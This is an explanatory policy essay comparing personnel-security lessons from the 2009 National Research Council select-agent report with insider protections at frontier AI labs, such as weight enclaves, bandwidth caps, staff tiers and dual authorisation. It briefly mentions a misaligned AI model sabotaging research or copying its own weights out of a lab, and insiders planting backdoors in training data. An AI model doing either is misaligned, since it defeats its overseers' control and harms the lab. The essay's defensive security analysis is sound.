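# The 2009 National Research Council report on select agents as a model for personnel security at AI labs

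## The anthrax letters, the Select Agent Program and the 2009 report

Personnel security covers how an organisation chooses the people who have access to something dangerous or valuable, and how it notices if one of them later becomes a risk. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) studies this problem in laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. The Council, which advises the US government as part of the National Academies, took up the subject after the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) concluded that an Army scientist mailed the anthrax letters of 2001.

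Frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, now have a comparable problem. Some of their employees can access a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Writers on AI policy have drawn lessons from the American rules on pathogens, but none seems to have applied the 2009 report itself to AI labs, so a comparison has to start from the documents on each side.

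### The letters and the case against Bruce Ivins

Less than a month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to the television presenter Tom Brokaw, the *New York Post*, and US senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Twenty-two people developed anthrax between 4 October and 20 November, and five of them died. The investigation took seven years to reach a public conclusion.

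On 6 August 2008 the federal prosecutor for Washington, D.C., named Bruce Ivins as the only person responsible for the anthrax letters. Ivins, a long-time anthrax researcher at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases in Maryland, had died of an overdose eight days earlier, before prosecutors had charged him. Taylor (2008) set out the evidence against him in *Remarks Prepared for Delivery by U.S. Attorney Jeffrey Taylor at Amerithrax Investigation*. Investigators had traced the spores to a single flask, labelled RMR-1029, which Ivins had created and looked after. Access records showed that he spent more hours alone in the laboratory on nights and weekends just before each mailing than at any other time, and he could not explain why. He had written to a co-worker of "incredible paranoid, delusional thoughts at times". He also had a long habit of driving to other towns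 to post packages under false names.

Venable (2008), the law firm that represented Ivins, replied the same day that the public had wanted concrete evidence and had been "deluged with everything but". More damaging criticism came later from a National Research Council committee of scientists, whom the FBI had asked to check its work. The committee's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the genetic results were consistent with an origin in Ivins's flask but did not demonstrate it. Some of the shared mutations might have arisen separately in another culture, and the FBI had not rigorously explored that possibility. Taylor had described Ivins as one of a handful of scientists able to make such spores, but the committee found no scientific basis for judging the skill required, or for narrowing the time needed beyond a range of two or three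 days to several months.

The committee took no position on guilt. Its chair, Alice Gast, told reporters that the science was consistent with the FBI's conclusions "but not as definitive as stated" (Associated Press, 2011). The U.S. Department of Justice's *FBI and Justice Department Response to NAS Review of Scientific Approaches* said that the case had always rested on the whole investigation, never on the science alone. Congress's auditors later reported in GAO's *Anthrax* (2014) that the FBI had not given a measure of uncertainty for its genetic evidence, but they also declined to judge the FBI's conclusion.

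These doubts matter for anyone who wants to base policy on the case. If Ivins sent the letters, the attacker was an insider, meaning someone with authorised access who could misuse it or help others to do so. He had worked with anthrax for years and showed signs of trouble that colleagues could have seen, so attention to him during his employment might have helped a lot, whereas a check at hiring would probably have done little. If somebody else sent them, his night hours and e-mails were those of a troubled man who had attacked nobody, and a rule written to catch people like him would flag trustworthy people as risks while missing the actual culprit. The reviews weakened the genetic evidence and did not test the rest, so a sensible policy must be worth having in either case.

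The 2009 National Research Council committee mostly met that standard. The possible threats and motives it considered do not depend on who mailed the anthrax letters. The threats were an outsider who breaks in, an employee who carries pathogens out, and an employee who helps someone else, knowingly or not. The motives were ideology, money or other pressure, and judgment impaired by illness or a personal crisis.

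### The Select Agent Program in September 2009

Select agents are the pathogens and toxins that the US government lists as possible weapons and puts under special security rules. The 2009 report calls them BSAT, for "biological select agents and toxins". The list began in 1997 with 42 entries and had reached 82 by 2009: 40 that threaten people, 32 that threaten animals or plants, and 10 that threaten both. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, part of the health department, kept the list of human pathogens, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service, part of the agriculture department, kept the list of animal and plant pathogens. Together they ran the Select Agent Program.

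Before the letters, federal rules dealt mainly with the transfer of these materials between laboratories. Congress then passed two laws that extended control to possession and to people. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred several categories of person, convicted felons among them, from possessing select agents at all. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 added the duties that made up the system in 2009:

- An institution that held select agents had to register with one of the two agencies.
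- It had to have plans for physical security, for preventing accidents, and for responding to a theft or release. Government inspectors assessed the plans.
- Every person who was to have access needed the Attorney General's approval, which followed an FBI background check called the Security Risk Assessment.

The Security Risk Assessment was a search of criminal, immigration and terrorist databases, and a clearance lasted five years. In September 2009 the program had 388 registered entities and 13,609 cleared individuals, including students, technicians, maintenance workers and animal caretakers as well as senior scientists.

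In other areas of biology, the National Research Council pointed out, institutions had to establish that researchers were competent, but nobody checked whether they could be trusted not to do harm. Some scientists destroyed their collections rather than accept the cost and the screening. Staff at one research centre in New England told the committee that only about two of 20 students who began the training and clearance process had finished it. That figure is one centre's recollection, and it does not separate students put off by the rules from students who changed their plans, but it explains why the committee was so worried about the effect on recruitment.

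### The committee's task and its recommendations

The FBI's announcement about Ivins raised concerns about insiders, since the suspect had worked in a government laboratory. The growing number of laboratories equipped for the most dangerous pathogens was also a concern. Biodefence funding had increased it from five before the 2001 attacks to 15 or more in operation or under development by 2009. On 9 January 2009 President George W. Bush gave a working group of federal agencies 180 days to review all the rules on physical and personnel security for select agents.

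Staff of the White House's Homeland Security Council also requested two outside studies. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal advisory body, Looked only at personnel reliability, the assurance that people with access can be trusted, and reported in May 2009. The National Research Council had a wider charge. Its committee was asked to assess how well the existing rules protected against deliberate misuse, especially by insiders, and how they affected research. The committee could read the NSABB's report while it worked, but it reached its conclusions independently. It did not see the working group's report.

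The committee had about three and a half months, during which it met twice in person and made several site visits. It also looked at how nuclear power plants, university reactors and the aviation industry handle personnel reliability. It did not have time to cover two subjects it considered essential, the transport of select agents and cybersecurity. Because an AI lab's valuable assets are files, the omission of cybersecurity seriously limits the report's usefulness to AI labs.

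The committee started from six principles. Research on select agents is essential to the national interest, and it brings security and safety concerns with it. The Select Agent Program should concentrate on agents that someone might use as weapons. Policy should promote both science and security. Laboratories differ, and so do agents. Finally, the misuse of biological materials is taboo in every scientific community. From these the National Research Council arrived at nine recommendations, in substance:

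1. Laboratory leaders and the Select Agent Program should foster a culture of trust and responsibility, with training and practices for identifying and responding to personnel problems.
2. The government should set up an advisory committee of researchers, laboratory directors and security and safety specialists to guide the program.
3. The program should sort the list into risk groups by usefulness as a weapon, match the rules to the groups, and add or remove agents promptly.
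4. Laboratories should account for living agents by controlling access to them and recording who has it, and should stop counting vials.
5. The Security Risk Assessment should stay, but appeals should take in the circumstances behind a disqualifying fact as well as errors in the record.
6. The program should define minimum physical security requirements that hold across agencies.
7. Independent evaluators, with their own funding, should study the program's benefits and its effects on research.
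8. Inspectors should have laboratory experience and specific training, and agencies should harmonise their inspections.
9. Agencies that fund select agent research should create a separate category of money for security and compliance.

### What an insider at an AI lab could do

The closest counterpart in AI is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting frontier labs against the most capable states. It lists what such a lab must protect, starting with the models that the lab itself judges to have passed a capability threshold, whether or not they are products. As AI does more AI research, a model's value comes increasingly from use inside the company, so the most valuable model may be one that the public has never seen. The list also includes the research and software that would let a rival build something comparable, the data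 that goes into models, and the text and other output they produce.

An insider with access to a model's weights could copy them. A researcher could leave with the training methods, some of them memorised. An insider could also tamper with training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, or collect enough of a model's outputs to train an imitation. An employee could also let an outsider in to do any of this. Thiergart and colleagues count AI models as insiders too, since a misaligned or compromised model might sabotage research or copy itself out of the lab, but their first draft has no measures specific to that threat.

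The best documented case of an insider at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. From May 2022 to April 2023 he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account, according to trial evidence summarised in VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up, then founded another and became its chief executive. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the documents to his own computer. They described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explains. The published accounts of the case do not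 mention model weights.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). The defence had argued that he never used, transferred or tried to sell what he took (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant, or knew, that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but let the theft counts stand. On 1 September he was sentenced to one year less a day in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The following month the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him. By then he was appealing (MLex,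 *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The dates in Ding's case are more useful for personnel security than the verdict. According to the prosecution, he began stealing files three years after Google hired him, while a start-up was trying to recruit him. A background check in 2019 would have found nothing. His situation changed later, and the signs of it (a second job, a company of his own, a steady flow of files to a private account) appeared while he worked at Google. Ivins, if he was guilty, was also a trusted employee who became a risk later. Two cases are little evidence of how often this happens, and employers may never discover the more careful insiders.

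### The SL5 Standard

Version 0.1 of the draft that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 is the most direct AI counterpart to the 2009 report. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 to make it possible, by 2028 or 2029, for frontier labs to withstand attacks by leading states. Security engineers from the labs worked on the draft with government security specialists and data-centre companies. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of information security, Anthropic's deputy head of information security and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, but being listed does not imply endorsement of the contents.

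Its name and starting point come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. "SL5" stands for Security Level 5, a degree of protection that could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber powers. Thiergart and colleagues compare such an operation to 1,000 people who have expertise years ahead of anything public, spend years on the task with a budget of up to $1 billion, and can use a state's existing infrastructure and access. They expect the operation to use insiders as one of its routes of attack.

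Most of the draft concerns buildings, networks and chips, because those take years to prepare. For staff, it defines five levels of access, called SenL tiers, from ordinary corporate access at SenL-1 to custody of model weights at SenL-5. Vetting and monitoring get stricter at each level, and a separate document gives the details. The draft describes this system as the strongest approximation of government clearance that is feasible for private companies, but does not settle whether it is strong enough.

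The 2009 recommendations had a programme with statutory powers behind them, while the SL5 Standard is a draft that no lab has to follow. The 2009 committee was concerned with terrorists, criminals and employees in difficulty. The SL5 Standard addresses the threat from intelligence services, which can spend years recruiting one member of staff, so measures that would have been adequate for a pathogen laboratory may not be enough.

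## Deciding what to guard and who may reach it

Strict security is expensive and slows work down, so an organisation has to decide which of its holdings justify it. In 2009, the Select Agent Program applied the same security procedures to all 82 listed agents, although some would make far better weapons than others. The National Research Council committee concluded that such a long and varied list "dilutes attention from those that pose the greatest degree of concern", and might leave the country less secure.

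### Ranking agents by risk

In Recommendation 3, the committee proposed matching the rules for each agent to its usefulness as a weapon. It also wanted closer scrutiny of laboratories whose equipment could turn an agent into a weapon. The committee did not rank the agents itself because that was outside its task.

President Barack Obama ordered such a ranking ten months after the committee counted the agents on the list. The White House's *Executive Order 13546* (2010) gave the health and agriculture departments 18 months to designate a top group, Tier 1, of the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or for devastating effects on the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. Obama gave the departments 27 months to issue final security rules and asked them to consider shortening the list. The accompanying fact sheet, *Executive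 Order on Optimizing the Security of Biological Select Agents and Toxins*, linked the order to the anthrax case and to the growth of this research since 2001. The order does not mention the 2009 report, and a federal working group had also reviewed the rules, so it is hard to say how much the committee influenced it.

Obama also created a panel of officials from 15 federal departments and offices to advise on the ranking. The committee had wanted researchers and laboratory directors to guide the programme. The panel scored all 82 agents against 20 criteria, according to Occupational Health & Safety (2011). The criteria included ease of production, the dose needed to cause illness, the available treatments and the cost of decontamination. Biologists judged how much harm each agent could do. Specialists from the defence, homeland security and justice departments judged how likely someone was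 to misuse it, based on past weapons programmes and adversaries' known interest. An agent had to score highly on both to qualify for Tier 1.

The final rule, CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012), came out within days of Obama's deadline. It put 11 agents in Tier 1, including the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, the Ebola and smallpox viruses, and botulinum neurotoxin. It removed or exempted 13 agents and added three. Laboratories with Tier 1 agents had to meet new physical security standards and assess the suitability of staff both before they got access and while they had it. The agriculture department made parallel changes in APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2012).

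Many of the scientists and institutions that commented on the draft disagreed with the ranking. Some objected that several Tier 1 bacteria occur in nature and respond to antibiotics, while untreatable viruses were left out of the top tier. CDC defended its choice of the tularemia bacterium by citing its low infectious dose, its hardiness and its well-documented history as a weapon. It also refused to call the remaining agents "Tier 2", because it did not want to suggest they had become less dangerous and thought more levels would create needless work. The government therefore ended up with two levels rather than the graded series of procedures the committee had imagined.

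The committee wanted agents added to the list promptly, but that did not happen either. The SARS epidemic ended in 2003, CDC proposed listing the virus in July 2009, and the listing took effect in December 2012. Universities, companies and public laboratories had opposed the listing in ten comments, arguing that the extra rules would drive experts away from important work.

An AI lab could use the panel's two tests almost unchanged, asking how much harm a theft would cause and how much a capable adversary wants the item. An old model that free models have overtaken would score low on both. The SL5 Standard already reserves its strictest measures for "covered models", those above a capability threshold. But the lab sets the threshold and pays for the stricter measures when a model crosses it, so it has a reason to set it high. The government ranked the pathogens itself and published the 20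 criteria when commenters asked for them.

A threshold has an advantage over a list because it can cover a new model without anyone amending a regulation. But someone can steal the weights of a half-trained model before anyone has measured what it can do, so a threshold works only if the lab applies it early, based on the capabilities it expects the model to have.

Some assets are dangerous only in combination. CDC considered the Pasteur strain of anthrax too weak for Tier 1 but kept it on the list because a scientist could combine it with another weak, unregulated strain to recreate the fully virulent form. A training method whose parts are spread across several teams' documents might pose the same problem.

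### Why counting vials gives false security

Bacteria and viruses multiply, so counting vials is a poor way to detect theft. A scientist could take a trace too small to see from a vial, put the vial back in the freezer and grow a large volume of the agent within hours or a day. The vial count would not change. The National Research Council committee therefore called counting "unreliable and counter-productive".

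Recommendation 4 would instead control access to both stored stocks and working cultures. A laboratory would record which agents it holds, where it keeps them, and who can reach them, when, and for what purpose. The committee would still have laboratories measure what they ship to another site. It would also have them keep records of the amount of any toxin, since toxins cannot reproduce.

Part of this was already law. In 2005 the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.17 Records* required laboratories to record who took an agent out of long-term storage, who returned it and when. But the regulation in force in July 2026, eCFR's *§ 121.17 Records*, still requires an accurate, current inventory of stored agents. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Plan Guidance* also provides for audits, which may have to be done "vial by vial" where a laboratory stores select agents among other samples.

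The same guidance lets laboratories count sealed, tamper-evident containers instead of the vials inside them. This partly meets the committee's objection, since a broken seal shows that someone had access, which a count of vials cannot show. Ordinary counting can still reveal a lost vial or a careless thief, but a correct count does not prove that nothing was taken.

### From vials to model weights

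Copying a file leaves the original in place, so an inventory of model weights would look the same before and after a theft. To that extent, Recommendation 4 applies directly to AI labs, which need to control who can reach the weights and what those people can do with them.

A thief who steals model weights needs nearly all of a very large file to get a working model, whereas a trace of bacteria is enough to regrow a whole culture. A lab can therefore hinder theft by limiting how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights. Thiergart and colleagues propose enforcing this limit in hardware, so that it would hold even if an attacker had taken over the software undetected.

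Invented but plausible figures illustrate how much this could help. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters stored at one byte each, or 8 trillion bits in total. Sending the file through a link capped at 1 megabit (1 million bits) per second would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. The table compares three caps and shows how much plain text each would let through at six bytes per word.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time for the weights to leave | Text that can leave each second |
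|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | about 2 million words |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | about 20,000 words |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | about 200 words |

The times in the table assume that the thief has the whole link to himself. Storing the weights in fewer bits would shorten all of them. An intelligence service prepared to spend years on an operation could wait 93 days, unless the lab noticed in the meantime. A cap of 10 kilobits per second would defeat almost any thief, but a handful of AI systems writing at once could use it up, so it would also restrict the lab's own research with the model.

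Thiergart and colleagues have not yet chosen a figure. They suggest reducing legitimate traffic by summarising results before sending them out, or by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. They acknowledge that the method assumes a model much larger than the output its users need, and that a lab would need other controls if this stopped being true.

A cap on a network link does not stop someone from copying the weights onto a pocket-sized terabyte drive. The weights therefore have to stay on machines that few people can physically reach. In *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker expected weights to move into data centres but said that AI labs sometimes still kept them on researchers' laptops. Where labs still do this, limiting the data centre's connections protects very little.

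Training methods are even harder to protect. A researcher can memorise the idea that makes a model cheaper to train and explain it to a new employer in an afternoon. In a later report, RAND says that weights can be kept in one guarded place, whereas what it calls algorithmic insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise. Pathogen laboratories have the same problem, because scientists who leave take with them the skill of growing and handling the agent. Access control can limit how many people learn a secret, but the lab then depends on whom it chose and what they do later.

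### Enclaves, staff tiers and dual authorisation

The SL5 Standard controls access with nested networks. All work on covered models takes place on a network with no connection to the outside world. This network contains "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that hold the weights and run whatever needs direct access to them, such as training, answering queries and studying the model's internals. Each enclave occupies a single site. Only tested and cryptographically signed code runs there, and nobody may write and run code interactively. Researchers outside the enclave can send the model questions and receive answers, but they cannot open the file that holds the weights.

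An AI lab can let people use a model without giving them a copy, whereas a microbiologist approved to culture anthrax for an experiment necessarily has the anthrax, and the laboratory has to trust that none of it goes elsewhere. The committee wanted laboratories to record the purpose of each person's access. An enclave can also enforce that purpose, because it will not run code that nobody has approved.

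Under this separation, two enclaves may not connect directly, and any transfer above the bandwidth limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Labs that train one model across several data centres might have to stop doing so, or work very differently. Thiergart and colleagues list this among their main unsolved problems.

For staff, they define the SenL tiers by what a job gives access to, and not by seniority. The lab assigns every position a tier according to its access to covered models and to the infrastructure that protects them, and reviews the assignment each year. Duties accumulate with access:

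- **SenL-1 and SenL-2** require a standard confidentiality agreement and an acknowledgement that the company monitors its staff.
- **SenL-3** adds a duty to report foreign contacts, and restrictions on second jobs.
- **SenL-4** adds notice of travel and an acknowledgement of the dual authorisation rules.
- **SenL-5** adds special protocols for custodians of the weights, and restrictions after they leave.

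The Security Risk Assessment does not distinguish between positions. In 2009, an animal caretaker with access to select agents underwent the same check as a senior scientist. Ranking positions as well as materials is an improvement, at least in principle.

One rule in the draft may undo much of its tiered system. Every terminal on the protected network has to be inside a hardened area called a Red Zone, and only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Taken literally, this would require a SenL-5 colleague to escort a SenL-3 researcher for the whole working day. A lab would have to either employ many escorts or promote most of its researchers to the top tier, and promoting them would put nearly everybody back under one set of rules.

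Dual authorisation requires two authorised people to approve any critical operation, so that no one can carry it out alone. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must be a SenL-5 custodian. A lab can enforce dual authorisation by splitting a cryptographic key between two people so that neither part works without the other. Thiergart and colleagues consider dual authorisation especially important because private companies cannot vet people as thoroughly as governments can. Two people must also be present in a Red Zone at all times.

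The 2009 report contains a similar-sounding rule, "no one works alone", which the National Research Council committee regarded as a safety measure with indirect benefits for security. Under this rule, one person works while in direct communication with a second who could arrange a rescue. The committee wanted it only where a risk assessment showed a need for it. The second person need not be in the room, understand the work or approve any of it, so a scientist could satisfy the rule by radio and still steal a sample. For security, the committee preferred entry and exit logs and electronic identity cards.

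Logs help investigators after an incident, as they did in the Ivins case, while dual authorisation can prevent one. Dual authorisation fails if the two people conspire, or if the second approves whatever the first requests. The federal security catalogue on which the SL5 Standard builds suggests rotating who gives the second approval to make collusion harder, but this requires giving more people the highest access.

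### Inspection, evaluation and cost

In 2009, inspectors from CDC or the agriculture department visited every registered laboratory. The defence and homeland security departments often did their own inspections of work they funded, and some state and local authorities inspected laboratories too. Laboratories complained of conflicting instructions, and of inspectors who enforced the letter of a rule without understanding the science. Recommendations 6 to 9, on physical standards, evaluation, inspectors and funding, address these complaints and related problems. Each laboratory wrote its own security plan to suit its building, but the guidelines were so broad that operators and inspectors could not tell what was sufficient. The committee wanted independent evaluation because it refused to base policy on "dueling anecdotes". Grants often paid for a secure building, but the guards, cameras and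 upkeep cost far more than the overheads that grants covered.

Obama's order addressed the complaint about duplication by giving agencies six months to plan coordinated inspections whose results they would accept from one another. It also required them to review every year any of their own requirements that went beyond the common rules. There was still little evidence on costs. When CDC issued the 2012 rule, it said that site-by-site figures had not been readily available during drafting.

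Security programmes are hard to evaluate because their successes produce no visible event. The fullest assessment with AI in mind is *Catching bugs*, by Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They report that the Select Agent Program suspended or revoked 10 registrations between 2003 and 2016, when about 300 entities were registered, and judge its effect to be positive. The comparison makes the Program look slightly better than it should, because it sets 14 years of sanctions against the number of laboratories in a single year, and there were 388 in 2009. The sanctions show that inspectors found serious violations and acted on them, but nobody knows whether any of the ten laboratories would otherwise have had an agent stolen.

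Their figures on risky experiments are more direct evidence that the Program changes what scientists do. From 2014 to 2021 it received 113 requests to run experiments that might need special permission. Twenty did need it, and the Program refused eight of those.

The evidence of harm to research is mixed. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, more than 20% of select agent researchers reported that the rules affected their collaborations, and about 40% had spent research money on security upgrades. One official at a high-containment laboratory told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that a colleague faced a year's wait for registration. But a 2015 literature review they cite found contradictory evidence on whether the Program had held back innovation. Rita Colwell, who chaired the 2009 committee, warned in the preface to the National Research Council report that some measures would make the research harder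 to do without making it more secure, and this evidence does not settle whether she was right.

### The Program as a model for AI, and who inspects AI labs

Anderson-Samways and Acharya chose the Program because dangerous biology resembles AI. Both fields move fast, their risks are hard to forecast, and research can cause harm before there is any product. They conclude that a government can require a licence for high-risk research without burdening everybody else, and that federal inspectors can be competent to judge a technical field, although governments have found AI specialists hard to hire. Their evidence for the Program's success comes partly from interviews with three former CDC officials, and they acknowledge that some of their lessons come from general arguments about regulation.

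Their main criticism is that the Program's list covers pathogens already known to be dangerous, while the worst biological risks may come from engineered ones that do not exist yet. Canada keeps a list too, but it also requires a licence for potentially dangerous work with novel pathogens, and applicants have to assess the risks and plan how to control them. Anderson-Samways and Acharya recommend a similar combination for AI. They concede that such risks may be too uncertain for experts to estimate, and in that case they would consider slowing or pausing development.

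This criticism matters more for deciding which AI research to permit than for protecting what a lab already has. A security team can know that the newest weights need the best protection without foreseeing every use of a stolen model. But it needs to revise its ranking of what to protect as models change, and much faster than CDC revised its list.

AI labs have had no equivalent of the Program's inspectors. When Mitch, Malone and colleagues wrote *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025) for RAND, some companies had made voluntary security commitments, and audits and inspections were among the options for the future. Their strictest option closely resembles the Select Agent Program. Developers would register their models, receive a risk tier and submit a security plan. A new federal institute would inspect the developers and could suspend their operations. Mitch and colleagues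 expect this option to provide the most security and burden industry the most. They also describe security conditions for selling to the federal government, certification by an industry body, and voluntary cooperation.

Under the SL5 draft of March 2026, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify its facilities. Select agent laboratories, by contrast, face inspections at registration, at each three-year renewal, and at least once in between, often unannounced. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

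## Screening people before they get access

Even under tight controls, some people need access to select agents, and deciding whom to trust starts with the Security Risk Assessment. The 2009 committee considered several ways to make this check stricter and rejected nearly all of them, mostly for reasons that also apply to AI labs.

### The Security Risk Assessment

An applicant fills in a form and gives fingerprints, and the FBI searches federal databases for any of a fixed set of disqualifying facts. Congress listed most of them in the USA PATRIOT Act. According to accounts that the National Research Council heard, the drafters borrowed them from the Brady Act, a 1993 law on handgun sales, on the principle that someone who may not own a handgun should not handle dangerous pathogens. The rules exclude anyone who:

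- is under indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison, or has a conviction for one
- is a fugitive, or has a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces
- uses illegal drugs
- has a formal finding of dangerousness or incapacity through mental illness, or a past commitment to a mental institution
- is in the country unlawfully, or is a citizen of a state sponsor of terrorism (in 2009 Cuba, Iran, Sudan or Syria) without permanent US residence
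- is, on a federal agency's reasonable suspicion, a terrorist, a knowing associate of a violent organisation, or a foreign agent.

Any one of these facts permanently disqualifies an applicant, so a conviction at 19 still bars a scientist of 60. A rejected applicant receives the specific reason in writing and has 30 days to appeal, but only on the ground that the FBI's information is wrong.

Some of the criteria are narrower than they look. Depression, bipolar disorder and voluntary psychiatric treatment, even in hospital, do not disqualify an applicant. The form asks whether the applicant is currently an unlawful drug user, but nobody verifies a "no".

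By 10 September 2009 the Select Agent Program had processed 31,349 applications and rejected 192, or 0.6%. Fifty-eight of the rejected applicants appealed and 22 won. The rejection rate has stayed low. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program granted 4,210 approvals and barred 18 people, seven of them for being in the country unlawfully.

So few rejections might mean that the check is too lenient, or that employers screen out people with criminal records before sending any names to the FBI. The National Research Council pointed out that the figures fit both explanations, because nobody knows how many dangerous people apply.

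Of the 192 rejections, 22 (11%) were overturned on appeal. An appeal could succeed only on the facts, so at least those 22 were mistakes. Such errors are unsurprising, because one of the main criminal databases lacked the final outcome of about half its cases.

Recommendation 5 would let whoever hears an appeal consider circumstances such as how long ago the offence was and how the person has behaved since. Officials already weigh such circumstances for every applicant when they decide on federal security clearances. The committee confined this to appeals because rejections were rare and individual judgement is slow. An average check took 31 days in 2009, and researchers were already complaining about delays. The change would have treated a few dozen people more fairly without catching any more insiders.

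### Why a stricter test mostly flags the innocent

The committee's main reason for doubting stricter screening was arithmetic. Very few applicants are dangerous, so even a good test produces far more false alarms, meaning trustworthy people whom it flags as risks, than real discoveries. (A footnote in the 2009 report defines the related term "false positive" the other way round, as a liar who passes.)

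The National Research Council took its example from *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, which it published in 2003. In the example, 10 of an agency's 10,000 employees are spies, and everyone takes a polygraph test with an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The agency can choose how suspicious a reading has to be before someone fails. If it sets the threshold low enough to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. If it sets the threshold high enough that only about 40 loyal employees fail, 8 of the 10 spies pass.

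The table applies the same rates to an imaginary AI lab with 3,000 staff, 3 of them spies. The lab's figures are averages.

| Workforce | Setting | Loyal people flagged | Spies caught | Spies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 with 10 spies | Sensitive | 1,598 | 8 | 2 |
| 10,000 with 10 spies | Strict | 40 | 2 | 8 |
| 3,000 with 3 spies | Sensitive | about 480 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 3,000 with 3 spies | Strict | about 12 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

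With the sensitive setting, the lab would have to investigate about one employee in six, and there would still be a roughly even chance that at least one spy had passed. With the strict setting, there would be a roughly even chance that the test caught no spies.

A short formula shows how much better a test would have to be. Let *p* be the proportion of spies in the workforce, *s* the proportion of spies the test catches, and *f* the proportion of loyal people it flags. The proportion of flagged people who really are spies is then

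*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If 0.1% of the people screened are spies, and the polygraph flags 80% of spies and 16% of everyone else, then only 0.5% of the people it flags, or one in 200, are spies. For half of the flagged people to be spies, the false positive rate would have to fall from 16% to 0.08%, a 200th of the rate in this example.

A lab could instead test only the people with access to its model weights. If there were 50 of them, the sensitive setting would flag about eight loyal people, few enough to investigate properly. Foreign intelligence services would target these jobs, so spies may be more common there. But even if one of the 50 were a spy, about nine in ten of the people flagged would be innocent. A failed test could therefore justify investigating someone, but hardly dismissing them.

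The example probably overstates the polygraph's accuracy in screening. The 2003 study found that the test performs well above chance when examiners ask about one specific incident and the subject has no training in deception. Screening interviews cover a person's whole past, often in vague terms, and examiners then have to predict what that person will do. An intelligence service could also train its recruits to pass the test.

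Rejecting trustworthy people does more harm in fields where few people can do the work. The committee worried about losing senior scientists who might have no replacement, and about rejected applicants who stay in the same small field with a grievance. Frontier AI labs also recruit from a small pool. Screening can also make employers complacent. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology warns that an employer who introduces an honesty test may stop using video cameras, and that theft may then rise.

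### The committee's verdicts on particular tests

The committee advised against relying on polygraphs to screen staff. It acknowledged that they might deter some bad applicants or prompt confessions even if they could not detect lies, and that this might explain why some agencies keep using them.

**Integrity tests** are questionnaires about past dishonesty and attitudes to things like theft. Studies show they predict job performance and ordinary misconduct at work. By 2009, no research had linked the results to offences that matter for national security, and someone willing to steal laboratory equipment might still refuse to steal a pathogen for terrorists.

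**Personality tests** such as the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory look for mental disorders. Employers use them to screen police officers, pilots and nuclear plant workers. The committee found little evidence that any particular disorder makes someone more likely to become a bioterrorist. Research on imprisoned terrorists had found no more mental illness among them than in the general population. But those terrorists typically had ties to a cause and other people, so the finding may not hold for an insider acting alone. The committee accepted that employers might use integrity and personality tests for other purposes.

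The 2009 National Research Council report found too little evidence that drug tests would reduce the insider threat. But illegal drug use does reveal something about a person's judgement, so the report suggested considering a mandatory test for people who work with the most dangerous agents.

There was a stronger case for credit checks, since money has motivated many spies. But the Security Risk Assessment applies automatic rules, and no level of debt would work as a cutoff. Students often owe a great deal, and scientists from abroad may have no American credit history. The committee preferred to look for sudden wealth or reckless spending among people who already had access.

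### The 2011 panel on Bruce Ivins

A year and a half later, another group of experts concluded that better screening would have kept Ivins away from anthrax. At the Justice Department's request, the chief judge of the federal court in Washington had authorised a nine-member panel, most of them psychiatrists, to study his sealed medical records. CBS News' *Panel* reported their findings that he already had a long history of mental illness when the Army institute hired him in 1980, and that officials would have refused him the security clearance he needed if they had known. The panel considered this information "readily available in the medical record", according to *2001 Anthrax Attacks Were Preventable* (Ryan, 2011).

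Ivins left his psychiatric history off his annual medical forms, but he named a psychiatrist on his disclosure forms and signed several waivers of his medical privacy. Background investigators never interviewed her or read her records. When the anthrax letters arrived in 2001, a psychiatrist who had treated him in the late 1970s immediately wondered whether he had sent them, according to Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree*. The panel made 14 recommendations, and The Washington Times (2011) listed two that bear on screening: clearances should require consent to release medical records, and investigators should learn to recognise and pursue signs of mental illness.

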